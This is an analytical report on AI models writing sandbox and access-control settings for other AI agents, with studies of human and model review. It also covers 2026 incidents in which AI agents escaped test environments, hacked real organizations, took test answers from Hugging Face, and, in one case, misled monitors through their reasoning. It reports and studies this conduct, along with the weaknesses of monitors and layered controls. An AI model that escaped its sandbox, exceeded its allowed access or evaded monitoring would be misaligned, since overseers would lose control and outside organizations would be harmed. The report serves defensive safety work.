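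The third line would let a downloaded script read a password that the agent cannot read. Running programs is a special case because the agent must not run downloaded scripts outside the sandbox. If a developer permits the agent to do this, the solver reports the error.

Rules can also depend on what has already happened. For example, a rule can block an agent's outgoing connections after it reads a sensitive file. With fixed rules, the developer would have to forbid either the file or the connections from the start, even for tasks that never combine the two.

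Lu and colleagues describe a developer writing the policy, but the same check would work on a policy written by a model, though it would not catch every mistake. The condition would still hold if a model gave both the agent and the sandbox full internet access. The rule about passwords works only if someone has marked the file as containing one. After the check, another program translates the policy into rules for system calls, and a mistake there could allow access that the policy forbids. For example, Linux has two nearly identical calls for opening a file, `open` and `openat`, and a rule that covered only one would be useless. Lu and colleagues report no measurements of how well the system works.

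In two related systems, a model does write the policy. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from descriptions of the agent's tools, records of normal tasks, and attacks that got through. The normal tasks show which rules are too strict, and the attacks show which are missing. A solver checks the rules before use. In *Progent* (2025), a model writes a policy for the user's task and updates it as the task proceeds. A solver determines whether each update widens or narrows the agent's access, so the agent cannot gain access unnoticed.

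Another way to reduce errors is to write less configuration. An agent's limits are usually spread over several files, which can contradict each other. In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose writing a single short policy, which a compiler turns into Kubernetes network policies, sandbox settings and checks on the agent's use of tools. The compiler reports an error if, for example, the policy gives an agent a tool but doesn't open the network connection the tool needs.

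Someone would soon notice that mistake anyway, so the greater security benefit probably comes when access is removed. When somebody deletes a service from the policy, the next compilation should also remove its connection, whereas an engineer editing separate files could easily leave it open. A reviewer also has only one file to read.

But the compiler can't check whether an agent needs a service that the policy lists, so an unnecessary entry allows unneeded access in every file. Some rules also rely on AI detectors, for instance to recognize attempts to manipulate a model, and the compiler can't check whether a detector is right. Chen and colleagues call their work a position paper. They built prototypes, but only the part that decides which model answers a request is in production, and they didn't test policies written by a language model.

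### Agent sandboxes that models already write

People already use models for this work, mostly without such checks. Agent Safehouse publishes a prompt for getting Claude, Codex or Gemini to sandbox a coding agent on a Mac. The result includes shortcuts such as `safe-claude` and `safe-codex`, so a model can end up writing the rules for its own sandbox.

The prompt addresses several weaknesses described earlier. It instructs the model to deny everything by default, to ask the user for missing facts such as the location of the home folder, to ask before adding any access it is unsure about, and to explain each permission. The model also writes the checklist for verifying the installation, so a user who follows only that list may miss the same problems the model missed.

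OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, has a similar tool that turns a request in ordinary language into network rules (skills.sh, *generate-sandbox-policy*, 2026). The rules can cover individual functions if the user supplies full documentation of a service, but they are broader if the user gives only an address and a port. The tool is instructed not to demand more detail than necessary, which is convenient but means a vague request can produce a permissive policy.

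NVIDIA says agents can't reach their own policies, because the system enforces them from outside the sandbox. OpenShell fixes the rules for files and processes when it creates a sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent is running. Neither the company's documentation nor the tool's listing gives an error rate for the generated policies.

Models have also written the sandbox software itself. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a sandbox for code that an AI agent writes while answering questions about a database. GPT-5.5 Pro researched the design, and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, built a working prototype. The prototype runs a small version of Python inside WebAssembly, a technology that browsers use to confine untrusted code.

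Codex's work included 78 lines of C, a language in which Willison is not an expert. Willison read the code, had two models explain it and ran many tests. GPT-5.5 then tried to break out of the sandbox and failed. This test is useful, but GPT-5.5 had helped build the sandbox and could have missed the same flaw when building and testing it. Willison released the software as an early version and does not recommend it to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk.

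An error in the C code should be fairly harmless because it runs inside WebAssembly, which other people wrote and have tested for years. The functions that connect the sandbox to the main program are a greater concern because they run outside the sandbox, so one that does too much would give the confined code a way out.

Anthropic's Cowork, which lets Claude work with files on a user's computer, is a much more widely known case. In Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, says that Claude Code built "all" of Cowork. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* quotes him as saying "pretty much" all of it, and adds that the team already had prototypes.

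Cowork confines Claude in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Apple supplies the virtual machine software on Macs, and Windows includes its own (Willison, 2026), so Claude Code did not write the software that separates the virtual machine from the user's computer. Claude Code probably wrote much of the code that sets up the virtual machine, including which folders Claude can open and which network addresses it can contact, but Anthropic has not said publicly who wrote or reviewed those settings.

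## People who rely on generated configurations

Many of the systems described so far leave the last decision to a person. For example, an operator approves the form that Xumi's model fills in, and another reviews the Kubernetes files that KubeGuard produces. The safety of the result then depends on how well that person can spot rules that allow too much. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving reviewers model-written firewall rules or access policies with known errors and counting how many they find. But most studies of similar tasks suggest that people miss a lot without help.

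### A seccomp filter from ChatGPT

The closest case comes from the study by Alhindi and Hallett, in which seven experienced developers wrote seccomp filters for a small monitoring program. They could consult any source, and they thought aloud while the researchers watched their screens. One developer, who had sandboxed software for cars, used ChatGPT (version unspecified) because he expected it to be much faster.

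He ran the program under a tracing tool, pasted the list of system calls into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. The first version listed the calls to allow but also allowed all other calls by default, so it would have blocked nothing. He quickly noticed and corrected this. The new filter stopped the program after a few cycles, because the program renames its log file when the file gets too large and the trace hadn't captured that. He found the cause after a hint from the researchers.

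He didn't notice that the filter also permitted `execv`, a call for running another program. Unlike the missing call, this extra one had no visible effect. It was in the trace because starting the monitoring program requires it, but the program never needs it again. An attacker who took over the program could have used the call to launch other software.

This case shows that an experienced developer can accept an over-permissive filter from a model, even while checking it closely enough to catch another serious error. It doesn't show how often that happens. Nor does it show that ChatGPT was the cause, since another developer who copied the calls from his trace into a filter by hand also allowed `execv`. The ChatGPT user took the longest of the six who finished, but one person's time is poor evidence that the tool slows people down.

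Three of the developers tested their filters by making the program attempt something forbidden, a method that finds only the openings the tester thinks to try. One of them tried `execv`. Another had allowed `execv` by hand, but he evidently tested something else.

### Confidence in AI-assisted work

The best-known finding about trust in AI assistants comes from Perry and colleagues (2023), who gave security tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who had help from Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, but papers still cite it, including *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers.

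Other experiments have mostly found smaller effects or none. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of them. In one, students using Codex wrote at most 10% more critical security bugs. In the other, GitHub Copilot made code more secure on complex problems and made no difference on simple ones.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a web application using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

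Mousavi and colleagues ran an experiment with 44 professional developers, who each did one task with Copilot (using GPT-4o) and one without. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%. None of the solutions the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Yet the developers rated only 3 of their 44 attempts with Copilot as insecure and 8 of the 44 without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. Overconfidence was common in both conditions, so Copilot may have had little to do with it.

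Only two of the developers deliberately raised security in their prompts to Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone that they would grade the code's security. One of the two received several recommendations and submitted the code without acting on them.

The researchers later continued 38 of the conversations by asking Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings but added only 42% of the missing checks on a server's name. On the Gmail task, it overlooked three missing protections entirely. As with the Terraform prompts, a general request for security helps but leaves serious gaps. All these experiments concern program code, so they are better evidence of people's habits than of error rates in configurations.

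### Reading a policy and reading a summary

Part of the difficulty is the text reviewers have to read. PolicySummarizer, the tool that computes which files an access policy allows, gives them a simpler summary. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested it with 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers. On average, participants rated their experience with AWS access policies at about 3 out of 5. They did two tasks, first using the policy's text and then using the tool's summary.

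In the audit task, the policy contained several restrictive statements as decoys and one wildcard statement that opened every storage bucket. Participants had to list everything the policy allowed and name one exposed path outside the reports bucket. In the change-review task, they compared two policies and listed any paths that had become accessible and any that had become inaccessible. The policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the correct answer was "none" for both lists.

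| Question | Correct from the text | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Audit: list everything allowed | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Audit: name an exposed path | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Change review: paths added | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| Change review: paths removed | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The policies in the last row had no faults to detect, so the summary prevented false alarms, in which people saw changes that hadn't happened. False alarms waste time, and someone who wrongly thinks a permission has disappeared might add a new one to restore it. The researchers emphasize this row but describe the result as an improvement in detecting faults.

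The audit is better evidence about missed openings. Working from the text, 16 of the 41 participants failed to describe how much the policy exposed, although some of them had noticed that it exposed something. With the summary, everyone got this right. (Oddly, six people still couldn't name an exposed path.)

Since everyone used the tool second, practice could explain part of the improvement. To estimate how much, the researchers took the question where the tool helped least, on which wrong answers fell from 12 to 6, and assumed that practice caused the whole drop. If practice also corrected half of the 25 errors on the last question, correct answers would rise from 16 to 28.5, well short of the 38 observed. This calculation assumes that practice corrects the same share of errors on every question, but the gap is large enough that the summary probably helped too.

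The study used only two scenarios and no model-written policies. Reviewers also can't learn from a summary what a policy ought to allow, so they still have to know that already or ask someone who does.

### Experts and intrusion-detection rules

*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) had people review rules that a model wrote for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for signs of an attack. Rules like these raise an alarm but do not block traffic. A rule that is too broad causes false alarms, and one that looks for the wrong thing misses the attack, but neither opens a port. The study therefore provides evidence about how people judge generated rules, but not about rules that grant too much access.

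The researchers tested 27 open models, all well behind the best models of December 2026. Snort accepted 1,863 of the 2,871 candidate rules, or 65%. For the best of the 27 models, it accepted 85% to 87%. These figures include rules that were corrected automatically, and about 55% of the valid rules needed at least one correction.

The researchers contacted 137 people, and ten completed the study. Most were academics or security researchers, and only four had at least three years' experience with intrusion-detection software. The ten reviewed rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, one of the two best models. They judged the rules positively only 37.5% of the time, even though the researchers had already filtered out hallucinations and bad explanations. Reviewers found mistakes that Snort's syntax check can't catch. One rule checked port 22 although the service used port 2222, and another was labeled as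 detecting SSH password guessing but matched file-sharing traffic.

Di Filippo and colleagues conclude that experienced reviewers could find problems even in large networks, while the others struggled. The evidence is thin. If each person judged four rules, as the figures imply, the four experienced reviewers approved 5 of 16 and the other six approved 10 of 24. That difference could easily be due to chance. The study also had no answer key, so nobody knows which approvals were mistakes.

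The reviewers put little trust in a system that deploys its own rules, rating it an average of 2.0 on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated the need for a human in the process 4.3. The tools for finding sample attacks and testing rules scored slightly higher than the rule generator. None of the reviewers reported successfully using a language model to write a reliable rule from scratch, and those who used one at work mainly had it check syntax or explain existing rules.

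They also estimated that fixing a rejected rule would take a lot of effort, averaging 4.25 out of 5. One said an engineer would first have to research the vulnerability from scratch. If so, a generated rule saves little work unless the reviewer accepts it nearly unchanged.

### Approving an agent's commands

People who supervise an agent may have to make dozens of decisions in the middle of other work, whereas reviewers of a finished configuration can take their time. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user by default before running commands or changing files, and users are often said to approve 93% of these prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) attributes the figure to "one vendor" and cites Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure originated in that post, which gives no sample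 size, dates or method.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. Users rejected far more of Claude's plans, at 39%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To find out what people miss, researchers have to plant commands they know are dangerous.

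Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check in Claude Code's "auto mode" blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

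Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. People may do better in other settings. In Yan's simulated day, which had far fewer actions to judge, participants who decided every case blocked more than half of the unrequested actions. The automatic check may also do worse on real mistakes than on planted commands. In March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted.

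Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to production infrastructure, which would include many firewall rules and access policies. Reviewers would need to catch actions like one at the company, where someone asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the account, but an automatic check stopped it.

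People can also avoid prompts by writing rules that approve commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Some users' rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through an interpreter, as `Bash(python:*)` does for Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds practically equivalent, since a Python program can run almost any other command. The share of users with a rule this broad could be anywhere from about 24% to 48%, because Anthropic doesn't make clear whether its percentages for these rules refer to all users or only to those with rules.

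## Isolation failures around AI agents in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organizations during tests that were supposed to stay inside a simulation. In most of these cases, the test setup gave the agents internet access. The reports on these incidents and on an earlier outage at Amazon usually explain what was wrong with the settings, but reveal very little about who or what wrote those settings.

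### An offline test with an internet connection

The company Irregular builds simulated networks on which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but its machines were online. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. In seven runs altogether, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while trying to complete their exercises. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

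The internet connection was already open, so the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. They also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests, so safety depended on network isolation.

Anthropic gives two explanations for the open connection: a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. If Irregular had meant to allow internet access and Anthropic had expected none, checking the settings against Irregular's intentions would have found no fault. If neither company wanted the connection, it was an ordinary configuration mistake.

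Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports the second explanation, because it describes the access as unintentional. But Irregular also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. The two companies seem to have had no shared written list of the connections each exercise needed, so even a perfect checking tool would have had nothing to compare the settings with.

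The accounts also differ on how many test scenarios the fault affected. Irregular traces it to a single scenario, while Anthropic reports that its first three incidents involved three different ones. This may be because Irregular's account deals mainly with one incident, in which the target company's invented name matched a real website.

OpenAI and Meta also used Irregular's tests, and the same fault led to incidents with their models, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other customers.

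### How Anthropic found the incidents

The open connection didn't stop the exercises from working and, like the open SSH port in the earlier Terraform example, caused no complaints. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic only began looking for incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate one. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

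The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the many records quickly, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs, which included the fourth incident, in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The first search had depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests could be online, and such beliefs were the original problem, so the second search was better designed.

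Models can also miss incidents when they review the records. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because that model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

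### Reliance on a single layer

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the environment's own configuration. It lists three things that should have backed this up: explicit limits in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

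The prompt offered little protection because it described the network instead of setting a rule. A model that reads "you have no internet access" and then finds a connection has no instruction about what to do. The false description may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to think that real systems were simulated. Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A model can still ignore an instruction, so instructions can't replace network settings.

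Anthropic had been strengthening its own systems since April. For example, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those in partners' environments.

Under the new rules for partners, hacking tests have no internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service stay outside the environment. Partners must verify the configuration before every evaluation. A simple check is to run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a few outside addresses, and every attempt should fail. This can't prove that every route is closed, but it would probably have exposed the connection in Irregular's environment.

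Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This uses the model to check the settings, regardless of who wrote them.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described a similar exercise on its own research platform. In the approach that took the least human effort, a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code for security flaws. In another, an agent started with an ordinary researcher's access to a test copy of the platform and tried to reach information it wasn't allowed to see. The findings also applied to the live platform.

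### A software flaw at OpenAI

In OpenAI's incident, the test environment had no direct internet access, and its settings let the models contact the outside world only to install software packages through a program called Artifactory. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to their test.

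The owner of a system can find a configuration error by reading or testing the settings, and can usually correct it by changing a few lines. A software flaw is in the program that carries out the settings or provides a permitted service, so a scanner may find nothing wrong with the configuration file, and a solver may confirm that the file matches its specification. The owner depends on the program's maker to fix the flaw. A more careful author of the configuration, human or AI, could have prevented the incidents in Irregular's environment but probably not the first step of OpenAI's incident.

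Even so, configuration affects how much harm a software flaw can do. Every permitted service exposes the program behind it to attack, so a test that didn't need to install packages would have been safer without Artifactory. The models also had to move through other parts of OpenAI's research network before they reached a machine with internet access, and tighter settings there might have stopped them. The first response OpenAI lists is to control infrastructure configuration more strictly until the flaws are fixed, even though this slows research somewhat.

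OpenAI therefore had incidents of both kinds. The one in Irregular's environment was a configuration error, and OpenAI itself called it a "testing-environment misconfiguration".

### Internet access by choice and a setup error

A third possibility is that the settings do what their owner wanted, but the owner has misjudged the risk. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test for which the institute deliberately enabled internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

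The institute had deliberately opened the connection so that agents could download tools, but the setting was over-permissive because that task did not require access to the whole internet. The institute had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these tests. Internet access had been the default, but the institute will now require a reason for granting it.

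This test also had a misconfiguration, but in the task prompt rather than the network. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The institute thinks this may have encouraged the behavior, but some agents acted the same way with correct instructions.

Another error by the institute came to light on December 1. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no intentional way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, but a setup error had given the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

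This error affected only a simulation, so it harmed only the measurement. The result is still impressive, but it doesn't show how often the model would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The case also shows that a mistake in setting up a test can undermine a carefully reviewed design.

### Who wrote the settings

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a production outage that involved Kiro, the company's coding agent. Amazon attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls and called it user error, not an AI error. Both kinds of error could have contributed, because a harmful action requires an agent that chooses it and permissions that allow it.

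For each incident, the table shows what is known about whether a model wrote the settings:

| Incident | What was wrong | Did a model write the settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by Irregular of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | An internet connection was open by mistake | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | A permitted program had an unknown flaw | Unknown, and the settings were not the main fault |
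| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The institute chose to allow internet access | Unknown, though people made the choice |
| UK AI Security Institute, December 2026 | A setup error gave the model a head start | Unknown |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Access controls were misconfigured | Unknown, but Amazon blames user error |

Two news reports don't establish who wrote the faulty settings, though both could give the impression that people did. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) describes the testing environments at both Anthropic and OpenAI as built by humans. This may be true, but an engineer who builds an environment may ask a model for the network rules. In CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the quoted phrase refers to Irregular's failure to notice that the invented company name matched a real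 website, not to the internet connection.

Amazon's explanation, user error, comes closest to denying that AI was at fault. It doesn't establish whether a person or a model drafted the policy, because accepting an over-permissive policy from a model is also a user error.

These incidents show that serious developers and testers can run an environment for months without noticing that it is open. They are not evidence that models write unsafe isolation settings. They also don't show that people do worse, since nobody has ruled out that a model was involved.

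### Why incident reports give no error rate

The incident reports do not show how often models write faulty isolation settings, because they include neither the number of configurations the models wrote nor the number that were faulty.

The reports give some rates, but these describe what agents did. Anthropic's July figures amount to 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. In the UK institute's July test, the rate was 10 in 122, or about 8%. The institute's higher rate doesn't mean it made more configuration errors than Irregular, because it allowed internet access intentionally. The rates also depend on the models, the tasks and how many runs were online.

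The institute's figures also suggest that incident reports could miss many isolation failures. Its network was open in every run, but the investigation identified no unsanctioned action in the other 112. If agents behaved the same way on a network opened by accident, more than nine in ten runs would give no sign of the mistake.

Counting incidents doesn't give the number of faulty configurations, because testers use the same environment for thousands of runs and one bad setting can lead to several incidents. Irregular describes the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the same issue. Those cases might count as one configuration error or several, depending on how many environments shared the setting.

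Faults that cause no outside harm usually go uncounted. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox, but it doesn't say how many. Its spring review of training environments flagged more than 10% of those in use, which is the closest thing to an error rate. But the problems included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat as well as misconfiguration, so the share with faulty isolation is unknown. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings about training environments.

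Even a complete list of incidents that showed whether a model or a person wrote each sandbox's settings could mislead. Suppose models write the settings for 600 sandboxes and people write them for 400, and 5% of each group are faulty. That makes 30 faulty sandboxes configured by models and 20 by people. If one faulty sandbox in ten leads to an incident, the list would contain three incidents from models' settings and two from people's. Someone who saw only the list might conclude that models are less reliable, although the error rates are identical.

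Verdet and colleagues could calculate failure rates for human-written infrastructure code because they scanned hundreds of projects, whether or not anything had gone wrong in them. A similar study of sandboxes would need to sample configurations before any incident, with a record of who drafted each one, who approved it and which connections it was supposed to allow.

Incident reports could at least start including that record. METR's investigation might supply some of it for the Anthropic cases, since its agreement gives it wide access to the company's records and employees. But Irregular built the faulty environments, and Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention access to Irregular's staff or files.

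## What follows when AI systems build isolation for other AI systems

Nobody has established whether a model wrote any of the faulty settings behind the 2026 incidents. Models will probably write more such settings in future, though, because AI developers now give agents much of their own engineering work. Some of those settings will confine other models, including newer versions of the one that wrote them. The argument that this is dangerous has four premises:

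1. AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, including infrastructure code.
2. The configurations that models write have flaws at a measurable rate.
3. A capable system inside a sandbox may find the one gap that lets it out.
4. A model that reviews the settings may miss the same gaps as the model that wrote them.

If all four are true, a model could escape from a sandbox that a developer trusted because two other models had found nothing wrong with it. This could happen without any model sabotaging the sandbox.

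### How much engineering agents do

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents' abilities may not have improved this fast.

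Success depended heavily on the type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. When an agent fails, people who step in have a chance to notice bad settings. An agent can also complete a task while leaving too much access open, because an over-permissive configuration file usually lets the task finish.

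OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the series, reports that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output in January and has grown since. Staff also find agents very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because demand fell. The temptation to loosen rules is greatest during troubleshooting.

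*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure relies partly on ratings by Claude.

These figures make it likely that models write some sandbox settings, but they don't show how many, because none of them covers those settings separately.

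### The chance of at least one gap

Existing studies measure how many scanner rules a file breaks or how many unneeded actions a policy allows. None reports the share of files with a gap that a contained system could use to get out, which is the figure this argument depends on. The calculation below therefore uses an invented rate and is only an illustration.

Suppose that 2% of generated files have such a gap, that a research cluster's isolation depends on 50 files, and that the gaps occur independently. The chance that all 50 files are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one gap is about 64%. Other rates and numbers of files give these results:

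| Share of files with a serious gap | 10 files | 50 files | 200 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Gaps in files from a single model are unlikely to be independent, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. If each of 50 files has a 2% chance of a gap and the gaps are independent, the chance of at least one is about 64%. In the extreme case, where either all 50 files have the same gap or none does, that chance falls to 2%, but any gap affects every file. The average number of gaps is one in both cases (50 × 2%). A repeated gap is at least easier to remove, because anyone who finds it once knows what to search for.

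The calculation also treats every file as part of the outer wall. Some gaps would lead only to another barrier.

A gap in the isolation does no harm unless the contained system finds it. According to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), OpenAI's agents started looking for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their testing environments.

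The agents in the case Green describes used software flaws, so the case is better evidence of persistence than of skill at finding misconfigurations. But a badly written rule is usually easier to exploit than an unknown flaw in a program. In Irregular's tests, the connection was already open, so the models hardly had to search.

### What a second layer adds

AI developers combine sandboxing with other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. These layers help less if they fail at the same time.

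As a second illustration, suppose that each of two layers fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of ρ (0 means no relationship, and 1 means they always fail together), the chance is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is the failure rate of each layer. With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the rate for independent layers. Put another way, once one layer has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about one in three instead of one in twenty.

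The correlated layer is still well worth having, because it reduces failures from 5% to 1.7%. In this formula, a second layer provides 1 − ρ of the benefit of an independent one, which is 70% here.

Security layers can fail together if one model writes both the sandbox's settings and the monitor's rules, or if the layers rely on the same false assumption, as happened with Mythos 5 and the monitors that missed its break-in.

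### Errors that models share

Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which had 71 models, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

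More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for models sharing a company or design. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A model reviewing a firewall rule would fail in the same way if it shared a misconception with the model that wrote the rule. But these results come from exam questions and from models dating from 2025 or earlier.

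Evidence on programming is more directly relevant. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs by majority vote. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

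If a second layer behaved like these programs, a 44% benefit would mean a correlation of 0.56, and the two layers in the earlier example would fail together 2.9% of the time. If a single model were used for both layers, they would fail together more than 3.5% of the time. The analogy is loose because a reviewer looks for faults in a finished file, while each of these programs solved the problem from scratch.

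*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-launch program separately. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron and colleagues gave the task to coding agents from several companies, then ran a million inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

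Voting still reduced failures substantially, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, which every agent had received. If the instructions for a sandbox omit the connections it needs, a second model has to infer them too.

None of these studies tested a model reviewing another model's configuration. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) discusses several papers on AI code review and finds that none directly measured the failures that the generating and reviewing models share. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 30 pieces of work for review by the same model and by models from other companies, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. This design can't separate a reviewer's independence from its general ability, so a good result for an outside model might only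 mean that it is a better reviewer.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), however, found that model-written tests focus on the kinds of errors models make and miss far more bugs in human-written code than in model-written code. The paper treats this as a weakness, but it is mildly encouraging for model-written sandboxes, because a model reviewing one may check for the right kinds of errors.

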